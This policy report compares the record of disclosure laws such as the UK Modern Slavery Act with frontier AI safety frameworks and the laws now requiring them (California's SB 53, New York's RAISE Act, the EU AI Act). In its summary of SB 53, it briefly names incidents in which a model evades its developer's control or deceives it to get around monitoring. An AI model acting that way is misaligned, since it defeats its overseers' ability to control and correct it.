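# What Past Disclosure Laws Predict for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

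## How is a disclosure law meant to work, and how can its effect be judged?

A disclosure regime is a set of voluntary or legal rules under which companies publish specified information about their conduct or risks. Financial reporting is the best-known example. After the crash of 1929, the US Congress required companies that sell stock to the public to reveal their earnings and liabilities. Legislators later applied the same approach to food labels, factory pollution and hospital deaths. Since about 2010, they have extended it to forced labour in supply chains, minerals that finance armed groups, climate risk, and companies' social and environmental records.

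Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models have published frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how the developers assess and limit catastrophic risks from those models. These documents were voluntary at first, but laws in California, New York and the European Union now require them. Codification, the step at which a voluntary reporting practice becomes a legal duty, is so recent in AI that there is little direct evidence of what it will achieve. Older disclosure regimes have produced years of reports, which researchers have counted, read and graded.

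### From a published report to a changed company

A pollution disclosure law makes a factory publish its emissions and relies on other people to react. It doesn't limit emissions, as a standard does, or put a price on them, as a tax does. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes disclosure as a cycle. The law compels a company to publish something new. Investors, buyers, officials, journalists or employees take in the information and act differently because of it. The company notices, calculates what their reaction will cost or earn it, and changes a product or a practice.

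Los Angeles County's restaurant grading law is a simple example. Since 1997, it has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade as they decide where to eat, and letter grades are familiar from school. Owners watch their revenue closely. Early research that Fung and colleagues reviewed found that revenue rose 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and fell 1% at C-grade ones, while average hygiene scores improved by about 5%.

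*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) argues that information changes behaviour only when it becomes "embedded" in a decision people already make. It has to serve a goal the reader cares about, arrive when and where the reader can use it, and be easy to understand. Similarly, managers at the disclosing company respond if readers' reactions affect profit or reputation, reach them through channels they already watch, and are recognisable as reactions to the disclosure. Of the eight American policies the book compares, only restaurant grades and corporate financial reporting were highly embedded in the decisions of the companies that had to disclose.

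A disclosure law can fail at any step. US employers must give workers safety data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but in one evaluation of 150 sheets, only 11% were accurate on all four subjects checked. Workers understood about 60% of what they read, and those who did understand often had no other job to go to. Notices of plant closures are easy to understand, but the law requires them only 60 days ahead, after the company has made its decision. Companies may also respond only on paper, as when some manufacturers cut their reported toxic emissions by changing how they estimated them.

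A disclosure law can also fail to achieve its purpose even when both readers and companies respond to it. Congress wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, and they looked at fat and ignored calories. Food companies responded by introducing low-fat versions and left their main products largely unchanged.

Disclosure laws often work through readers other than the ones legislators had in mind. When Congress made factories publish their toxic emissions in 1986, most home buyers ignored the figures, but federal regulators, who had lacked reliable data for years, used them. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out. Similarly, few borrowers consulted banks' published mortgage lending records, but community groups did. These groups had leverage because a second law required regulators to consider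 a bank's lending to poorer neighbourhoods before approving a merger. Fung and colleagues rated mortgage disclosure highly effective and the toxic emissions reports only moderately so, partly because it was unclear whether the reported cuts had improved anyone's health.

### The case against mandated disclosure, and the replies

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) surveyed evidence from consumer credit, medical consent, contract terms and many other fields in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They concluded that disclosure regularly fails because it requires too many people to get too many things right.

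Their account starts with lawmakers, who can require disclosure at almost no cost to the treasury and with little opposition. The US Truth in Lending Act of 1968, for example, passed the Senate by 92 votes to none. Legislators add items to the list of required disclosures after each new scandal and rarely remove any. Companies then have to work out what the list means, which is difficult when the requirements are vague. When they are detailed, even companies that want to comply can fail. The Federal Reserve Board's own pamphlets, issued to help lenders comply with its credit rules, broke those rules. Companies that would rather not comply can meet the literal requirements while ignoring their purpose. When American health plans had to disclose how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might influence treatment.

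Finally, disclosure can fail because people skip the documents, misread them or sign without looking, and every new document competes for attention with all the others. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Ben-Shahar and Schneider had three harms in mind besides wasted paper. Collecting data and drafting forms costs a small firm about as much as a large one, so the burden is heaviest for small competitors. A formally correct disclosure can protect a company in court, since a customer who received the form can no longer claim that a term was hidden. Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure rule may consider the problem dealt with and put off stronger measures.

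Other scholars accept much of this evidence but reject the conclusion. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, pointed out that the typical case in the book is an inexperienced person facing an unfamiliar and complicated choice, such as a first-time buyer with a stack of mortgage papers. Some disclosures aim to nudge behaviour rather than equip people for careful analysis, so the book's main argument does not apply to them. Bubb wanted regulators to test which disclosures work, with no presumption either way. Eric Orts of the Wharton School, in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, cited securities law, where accountant-certified reports probably reduce fraud without eliminating it. Orts also noted that a duty to report can push a firm to examine itself, even if no outsider reads the report. Some evidence supports this. After US law made senior executives sign their companies' toxic emissions reports,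 some told researchers that they had looked at their total emissions for the first time.

The critique partly applies to company reports on slavery, minerals or climate. Its evidence about readers comes mostly from patients, borrowers and shoppers, whereas readers of corporate reports are largely fund managers, officials, campaigners and journalists, many of whom read them for work. The critique's points about lawmakers and companies apply almost in full. Even professional readers can do very little with boilerplate, which is standard wording that would fit almost any company.

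### Four levels of effect

People who disagree about whether a disclosure law works are often measuring different things. Modern Slavery PEC's *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act* (2021), a report for a British research centre, separated three: whether companies meet the express requirements of the law, whether they behave differently, and whether slavery in their supply chains declines. It helps to divide the first of these again, because a company can publish a report with almost nothing in it. That makes four levels:

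- filing: a report exists;
- content: the report contains something specific to the company;
- conduct: the company acts differently;
- outcome: the harm falls.

Suppose a disclosure law covers 1,000 firms. Of these, 900 file a report, 300 file one that contains something specific, and 60 of those 300 change a practice. A minister could truthfully announce 90% compliance even though only 6% of the firms changed anything.

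Even the 6% may overstate the law's effect, because some of those firms would have changed anyway. If 4% of similar firms outside the law made the same change in the same year, about 40 of the 60 would probably have changed without it. The law would then account for about 20 firms, or 2% of those it covers. These figures don't measure the reduction in harm, which may be large if the 60 firms had the worst supply chains but very small if they were already the most careful.

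Evidence gets scarcer at each level. Anyone with a list of covered firms can count filings, though governments do not always keep such a list. Judging content takes trained readers and a scoring scheme. Judging conduct takes access to the company or an independent source of data. Outcomes are harder still to judge, as in the case of the Los Angeles restaurant grades. Early research credited the grades with a significant drop in hospital admissions for food-related illness, and the case became a standard success story. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grading began, and that the same apparent improvement appeared in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

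### How a procedure comes to count as compliance

Companies acting in good faith could still produce 900 filings and only 60 changed practices. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman offers an explanation based on American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination at work in very general terms and didn't specify what employers had to do about it. Managers and their advisers responded with visible measures such as written policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. Virtually every company now has an antidiscrimination policy, but women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs.

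The courts then adopted the employers' answer. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, traced how such structures came to be treated as signs of compliance, first by companies and later by judges. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to govern end up determining much of what it means. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined a representative sample of federal discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Act. Employers did much better where judges inferred fair treatment from the presence of a policy or procedure without examining whether it worked. This statistical association fits the theory well, though it can't fully rule out that those employers also had stronger cases.

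The result is symbolic compliance, or box-ticking, in which a company adopts the documents and procedures a duty calls for without changing its conduct. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec, reviewing the book, identified three conditions that favour it: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. Krawiec had financial regulation in mind, and Edelman's evidence concerns employment, so applying it to disclosure laws is an inference, but those laws can meet all three conditions. A law may tell a company to describe its due diligence (the work of finding, preventing and tracking harms) without fixing how much is enough. The harm may occur several suppliers away, where nobody measures it, and consultants and law firms sell templates for complying.

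Some of these structures do have an effect, or come to have one later. Robin Stryker argued in *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) that when managers reshape the law, the result is not always bad for equality at work. Catherine Albiston, in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), asked under what conditions a symbolic structure might become effective. For example, an employee can still try to use a grievance procedure that a company set up for show.

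### The four regimes compared

The table describes the four regimes with the longest relevant records, as legislators and regulators first wrote them. Many countries now have climate reporting rules, and the table uses the British rule as its example because it was early and grew directly out of a voluntary scheme. The British rule began as "comply or explain", which meant a company could omit a disclosure if it said why.

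| Regime | Voluntary forerunner | Law and year | Firms covered at first | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern slavery | Partial: ethical-trading codes and general responsibility reports | UK Modern Slavery Act, section 54 (2015); Australian Modern Slavery Act (2018) | UK: turnover of £36 million or more. Australia: revenue of A$100 million or more | UK: court order to publish. Australia: public naming. No fines in either |
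| Conflict minerals | Barely any: industry audits of smelters were only starting | US Dodd-Frank Act, section 1502 (2010); detailed rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (2012) | Companies that report to the Commission and need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold for products they make | General securities-law liability; no separate penalty |
| Climate risk | Full: recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (2017) | UK listing rule, for financial years from January 2021 | Commercial companies with a premium London listing | Fine or public censure by the Financial Conduct Authority |
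| EU sustainability | Long: reports under Global Reporting Initiative guidelines, from 2000 | Non-Financial Reporting Directive (2014); Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (2022) | 2014: large listed companies, banks and insurers with over 500 staff. 2022: about 50,000 companies, in stages | Penalties set by each member state |

These cases differ in how closely they followed the path from voluntary to compulsory reporting. Climate reporting followed it most closely. Companies had more than three years with the Task Force's recommendations before the British rule took effect, so researchers can compare reports from before and after. Sustainability reporting had a longer voluntary phase, but companies chose among several competing standards. Companies published few voluntary reports specifically on slavery and otherwise covered it in passages of broader reports. Congress made conflict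 minerals reporting a legal duty after almost no voluntary phase, so there is almost nothing to compare the first filings with. Researchers can use that case to study what happens after a law takes effect, but it tells them almost nothing about the effect of making a voluntary practice compulsory.

Four cases are also a weak basis for prediction, and they were not chosen at random. Fung and colleagues chose their eight policies because they were mature, had strong legal backing and had attracted plenty of research. They rated three as highly effective, three as moderately effective and two as ineffective, but those ratings don't show how often disclosure laws succeed in general. The same caution applies to modern slavery, conflict minerals, climate and sustainability, which are all well-known cases. Laws that both companies and researchers ignored left little to study. It is hard to say which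 way this biases the record, because prominent laws attract political support as well as critics looking for failure.

The regimes also differ in several ways at once. The British climate rule carries possible fines, covers large listed companies and has investors as its main readers. The British slavery law has no fines, covers thousands of firms that are not listed, and relies mostly on campaigners. If climate reports turn out better, we cannot tell from four cases how much of the difference comes from the fines, the firms or the readers. A percentage from any one regime is therefore a poor forecast for another. A failure that recurs at the same level in all four regimes is much better evidence of what to expect from a new one.

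## What do AI safety frameworks promise, and which laws now require them?

In most frontier AI safety frameworks, the developer's main promise is to add certain protections before releasing a model if tests show that it can do something very dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. If the protections are not good enough, the developer promises to withhold the model. The rest of the framework explains which dangers the developer looks for, how it tests for them and who decides whether to release the model.

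### What a framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research group METR, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The dangers they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that speed up AI development by doing expert-level research. Coverage varies by company. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and models whose aims diverge from their developers' intentions. Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere, a Canadian developer, focuses on more ordinary harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

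For each danger, a developer normally sets one or more capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for extra protection. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

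Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of a model's weights, the numerical parameters which it learns in training and which would give a thief the model itself. All twelve cover safeguards that make a released model harder to misuse, such as filters on users' questions and the model's answers. Fewer include the parts that could force a company to give up a product. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

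*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, reports that senior executives usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and may do so without the group, though a board committee can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's May 2025 framework, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and had to share it with the board and a separate oversight body. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version of its framework but referred only to an "appropriate governance function" in the next.

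### The voluntary phase

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. When METR first compared frameworks, in August 2024, it had only those three to compare.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the request of governments, and four more signed later. They agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

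Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the voluntary commitments, or 60%, had published a framework by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, had neither signed nor published. The rate across all developers of advanced models was presumably lower.

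In a parallel scheme, the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire in which companies can describe how they follow the code. Answering is voluntary, and the questions cover much more than catastrophic risk.

### How good were the documents before California's law applied?

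Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks that companies had written before California's law took effect, so their scores are a useful baseline for judging what the law changes. The scores are a less clean baseline for the EU because its rules began to apply in August 2025, before xAI and Google DeepMind issued the versions that were graded. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework could earn from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment. A partial treatment with few details earned 25%.

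Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company had already committed to each of these practices in writing, so technical difficulty can't explain the whole shortfall.

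The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median company 20%. AI developers could copy the risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. In risk analysis, the combined best practices reached only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods. Every company scored below 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept.

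The study's most important finding for a law that relies on these documents is that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. A company that says it "may" pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses, so the study scored such phrases lower than "will".

Two companies' wording became looser during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had written that it would update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable) as testing and its understanding of threats advanced. The next version of its framework said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

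Companies have good reasons to keep some flexibility. Nobody knows for certain which safeguards will work against abilities that models don't yet have, so a company that commits to a detailed measure may choose the wrong one. A company that sticks to a fixed threshold may also lose ground to rivals with weaker safeguards. Several companies therefore measure danger relative to what other developers do. Meta's top threshold, for example, applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. However, if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too.

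The scores are based on what companies write in their frameworks, not on what they do. A company with a thin framework gets a low mark even if it is careful, and one with detailed promises gets a high mark even if it ignores them. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results. A framework also earns credit for having a threshold even if that threshold is far too high to be useful.

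The percentages depend heavily on the grading criteria. Stelling and colleagues chose demanding criteria from industries with decades of practice, so the median score of 18% doesn't mean that the median company does 18% of what safety requires. Other graders rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5%, compared with SaferAI's 21%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. G42 earned the highest marks for its risk committee and external audits, which helps raise the 54% figure. If these scores rise later, that would be good evidence that the frameworks' content had improved, but it would not show that the companies' conduct had changed.

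### What California requires

The California Legislature noted in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, that the major developers already published voluntary frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

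- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must write a framework, implement it, comply with it and publish it on its website. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models that the company uses internally. The company must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of making a material change,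 it must publish the new version and a justification. This duty was not yet in force when xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their wording in 2025.

The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators shortly before the bill passed, explained that developers only have to say whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply by accurately describing a weak approach.

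But SB 53 goes further than disclosure by legally requiring companies to keep the commitments they publish. Because each company chooses what to promise, this gives companies a reason to promise less. The state can sue a company that wrote "will" and didn't follow through, but it would have a much weaker case against one that wrote "may". Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

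Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller companies, this report covers little more than basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They can include all of this in the model card they already publish.

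Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Office's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for both kinds of report, which members of the public can also use. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request. From 2027, the Office will produce an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

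The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Stealing the weights of a company's most dangerous model would therefore not trigger a report by itself if nobody had yet been hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. Only one category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

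SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report dangers or violations.

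### Penalties, audits and who is covered

SB 53 as enacted sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation and does not require an audit. Some published summaries give larger penalties or mention compulsory audits, probably because an earlier version of the bill had a $10 million maximum and required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the late amendments that changed these terms.

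Other errors may come from SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It included annual audits and penalties linked to the cost of computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's SB 53*. The guide wrongly says that SB 53 protects contractors who blow the whistle, but legislators had removed contractors from SB 53.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and only large frontier developers are liable for it. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty doesn't apply to them. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue, although several violations would cost more.

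Establishing which companies are covered is harder, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how much computing they used. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates these figures, put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, clearly above the threshold. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26, but it called this speculative and gave a likely range that extended below the threshold. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below the threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25. But when Epoch infers computing from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2, and an error that large could put GPT-4.5 above the threshold. Epoch gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

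Those estimates stop in mid-2025, and the disagreement matters less for newer models. The Assembly committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use roughly 100 times as much computing as was typical in 2023. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so a hundredfold increase would take a model to about 20 times the threshold. The statute also counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the total. The leading developers' current flagship models therefore almost certainly qualify, and Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025. It is less certain whether models from companies further behind qualify.

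More models will probably exceed the computing threshold over time. Epoch AI concluded from a projection that regulators who use such thresholds must either deal with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the law's definitions.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. It prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul had negotiated changes with legislators, and in March 2026 she signed New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which dropped the prohibition and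 adopted most of California's definitions and duties. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law firm Wiley wrote in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the two states' framework requirements use the same language. But California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, a small difference that could matter in court. New York also gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so.

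The larger difference is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers will pay for the office, which can write rules, including rules that require more reporting. These developers must file a statement with the office identifying their owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list would help outsiders see who is missing, which is difficult in California.

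The EU's AI Act covers many more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue threshold. Developers of these models can demonstrate compliance by following a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that requires them to have a framework. Signing the Code is optional, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

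The Code requires more specific content than either state does. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, signatories must define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. They must also report stolen weights as a serious security breach, even if nobody has been injured. But companies send the framework to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code therefore relies mainly on a regulator to read the frameworks, whereas the American laws make them public.

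| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for a framework | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
| Framework content | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | Specific requirements, including measurable risk levels |
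| Readers of the framework | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

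New York may eventually set minimum standards too. Another bill, introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026, would require the new office to adopt standards by July 2028 aimed at preventing "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The RAISE Act as signed lets the office demand more information from companies but, like SB 53, leaves companies to decide how strong their safeguards should be.

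## What did modern slavery statements achieve in Britain and Australia?

Section 54 of Britain's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* makes companies publish an account of how they deal with forced labour, servitude and human trafficking in their own business and among their suppliers. Like California's SB 53, it requires disclosure but largely leaves companies to decide how much to do about the harm. Karen Bradley, then the minister responsible, promised in the UK government's *Transparency in supply chains* factsheet that the measure would use pressure from consumers and investors. Australia passed a stricter version in 2018, and Canada passed one with fines in 2023. Comparing the three laws gives a rough test of whether tighter drafting produces better reports.

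### What section 54 requires

The duty covers any company or partnership, British or foreign, that supplies goods or services, does at least part of its business in the UK and has an annual turnover of £36 million or more. Every financial year, each must publish a statement of the steps it has taken to ensure that slavery and trafficking are not taking place in its business or supply chains. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it prominently from its homepage.

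A statement's content is almost entirely optional. Section 54 of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* lists six topics that a statement "may include": the company's structure and supply chains, its policies, its due diligence, where the risks lie and how it manages them, how effective it has been, and staff training. A company chooses its own indicators of effectiveness, and it may also state that it has taken no steps. According to the Act's official notes, section 54 requires no particular action beyond preparing the statement.

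In Britain, the only sanction for failing to publish a statement is an injunction, which the Secretary of State can seek from the High Court. No Secretary of State has ever sought one, according to the law firm Watson Farley & Williams. A company that lost such a case would pay no fine unless it then defied the court, and it could satisfy the order by stating that it had taken no steps against slavery.

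Section 54 also has no penalty for publishing false information. A private member's bill introduced in the House of Lords in 2021 would have made that a crime, punishable by prison or a fine of 4% of global turnover, up to £20 million, but it never became law.

### How many companies published a statement?

Estimates of non-compliance in Britain range from about one company in eight to two in five. The highest, 40%, comes from *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021) by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaigning organisation that ran the only public collection of statements and assessed more than 16,000 of them over five years. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates corporate reporting, commissioned Lancaster University to examine 100 companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market. *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (2022) reports that 12 of them had no statement.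 Flynn and Walker had reported almost the same rate in 2021, when they found that 43 companies in the FTSE 350 had no statement.

These figures are compatible because they measure different things in different companies. The two lower figures cover prominent listed companies and count only missing statements. The Centre's collection included thousands of less visible firms, and the Centre checked whether published statements met legal requirements such as a director's signature and a link from the homepage.

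The definition of non-compliance can greatly change the measured rate. Voss and colleagues found in 2019 that 40% of the fashion companies that had published a statement did not fully conform to the rules. Suppose that 12% of a group of companies publish nothing, and 40% of the rest publish a statement that breaks a rule. The group's non-compliance rate is 12% if only the companies that publish nothing count, and 47% if those with faulty statements count too.

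The result also depends on how hard researchers look. Two researchers who searched for statements from 130 suppliers to the British central government in 2019 and 2020 easily found 95. Some of the other 35 suppliers may have been covered by a statement on a parent company's website, but the researchers didn't check every parent company link. Counting all 35 as failures would have given a failure rate of 27%.

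The UK government couldn't settle the question from its own records, because companies didn't have to send it their statements. It opened a voluntary online registry in March 2021. In the Financial Reporting Council's sample, 72% of companies had put a link to their statement on the registry, and 87% had put one on their homepage. Most of the links led to a statement from 2019 or 2020 instead of the latest one.

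Even so, 88 of the 100 listed companies had published a statement under a law that no minister had ever enforced. For companies with a public reputation to protect, a legal duty and some outside attention were apparently enough to get most to file. That finding can't be extended to little-known private firms, and the Centre's higher figure suggests that many of them did worse.

### What did the statements contain?

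The Financial Reporting Council's study found that companies wrote much more about their policies than about whether those policies worked. According to Nida, the researchers judged only a third of the statements clear and easy to read. They found that 46% of companies described their slavery policies informatively, and that most gave no specific information on how the policies operated in practice. Overall, they called the statements "largely descriptive and superficial".

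Fewer companies reported acting on slavery risks than measuring them. About 39% reported at least one indicator of slavery risk and explained why they used it. A quarter published results for their indicators, and 12% confirmed that they had based decisions on them, according to FM magazine's *UK’s FRC highlights reporting obligations on modern slavery*. Just 3% said they had checked whether their existing business targets made slavery more likely. A target for cutting purchase costs, for example, can push suppliers to cut wages.

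The study of government suppliers is a useful comparison because the government, as a customer, could put pressure on these companies. The two researchers graded the 95 statements using a framework from the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of businesses and non-governmental organisations. The framework has 42 criteria across the six optional topics, and three levels of quality. Level 1 means basic conformity with the government's guidance, and the higher levels require evidence that the company made a real attempt to understand and manage the risks.

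Most suppliers reached level 1 on their structure and policies, but more than 30% fell short of it on each of the other four topics. Only one company, Vodafone, reached level 2 or higher on at least four topics. It described how it selected suppliers in three stages and surveyed their workers about hours and overtime, which are often signs of other abuses.

Most of what the statements left out was information a reader would need to judge the risk of slavery. Of the 95 suppliers, 93 described no work to map their supply chains and announced no plans for any. On a separate scale, the researchers rated 80 statements as showing no meaningful openness. Travis Perkins, a builders' merchant, wrote that it would set appropriate indicators during 2019, but the statement it published in April 2020 contained a single indicator, on training.

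The two researchers' scores differed for due diligence and training, where many statements fell on the border between level 1 and no level. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the differences hardly affect the finding that very few companies went beyond the basics.

Section 54 can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Hewlett Packard disclosed that eight of its suppliers had shown signs of modern slavery, including charging workers recruitment fees. Babcock, a defence and engineering company, wrote that its exposure was low and that it had identified no cases. A reader could conclude that Babcock had the cleaner supply chain, although the researchers considered Hewlett Packard's statement one of the most open. Searching several tiers of suppliers costs money, and a company that finds abuse must then either disclose it or leave it out. The Independent reported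 that, according to the Financial Reporting Council, companies were vague partly because they feared a public backlash.

### Did companies act differently?

The Modern Slavery PEC report, by researchers at Oxford University and the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, found that the statements had become longer and more sophisticated. It found no evidence that this necessarily meant more action, or that it told readers more about a company's risks. It also warned that the volume of detail could create an impression of good practice and deflect scrutiny.

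This is what symbolic compliance would look like, but the evidence is seriously limited because nearly all research on section 54 relies on the statements themselves. Like the scores for AI frameworks, this research measures what companies write rather than what they do.

In the Financial Reporting Council's sample, 61% of companies reported having slavery provisions in their supply contracts, and 33% reported requiring direct suppliers to pass their standards further down the chain. The study did not compare these shares with figures from before 2015, so it can't show how many companies added such terms because of the law. Adding a contract clause also takes the buyer little effort and leaves most of the work to the supplier.

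The requirement for board approval may also have had some effect. The law firm Linklaters argues in *UK government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties for modern slavery reporting* (2026) that the requirement already ensures some engagement by senior managers. That would fit the American experience with signed reports on toxic emissions. But a director can approve a statement without asking many questions.

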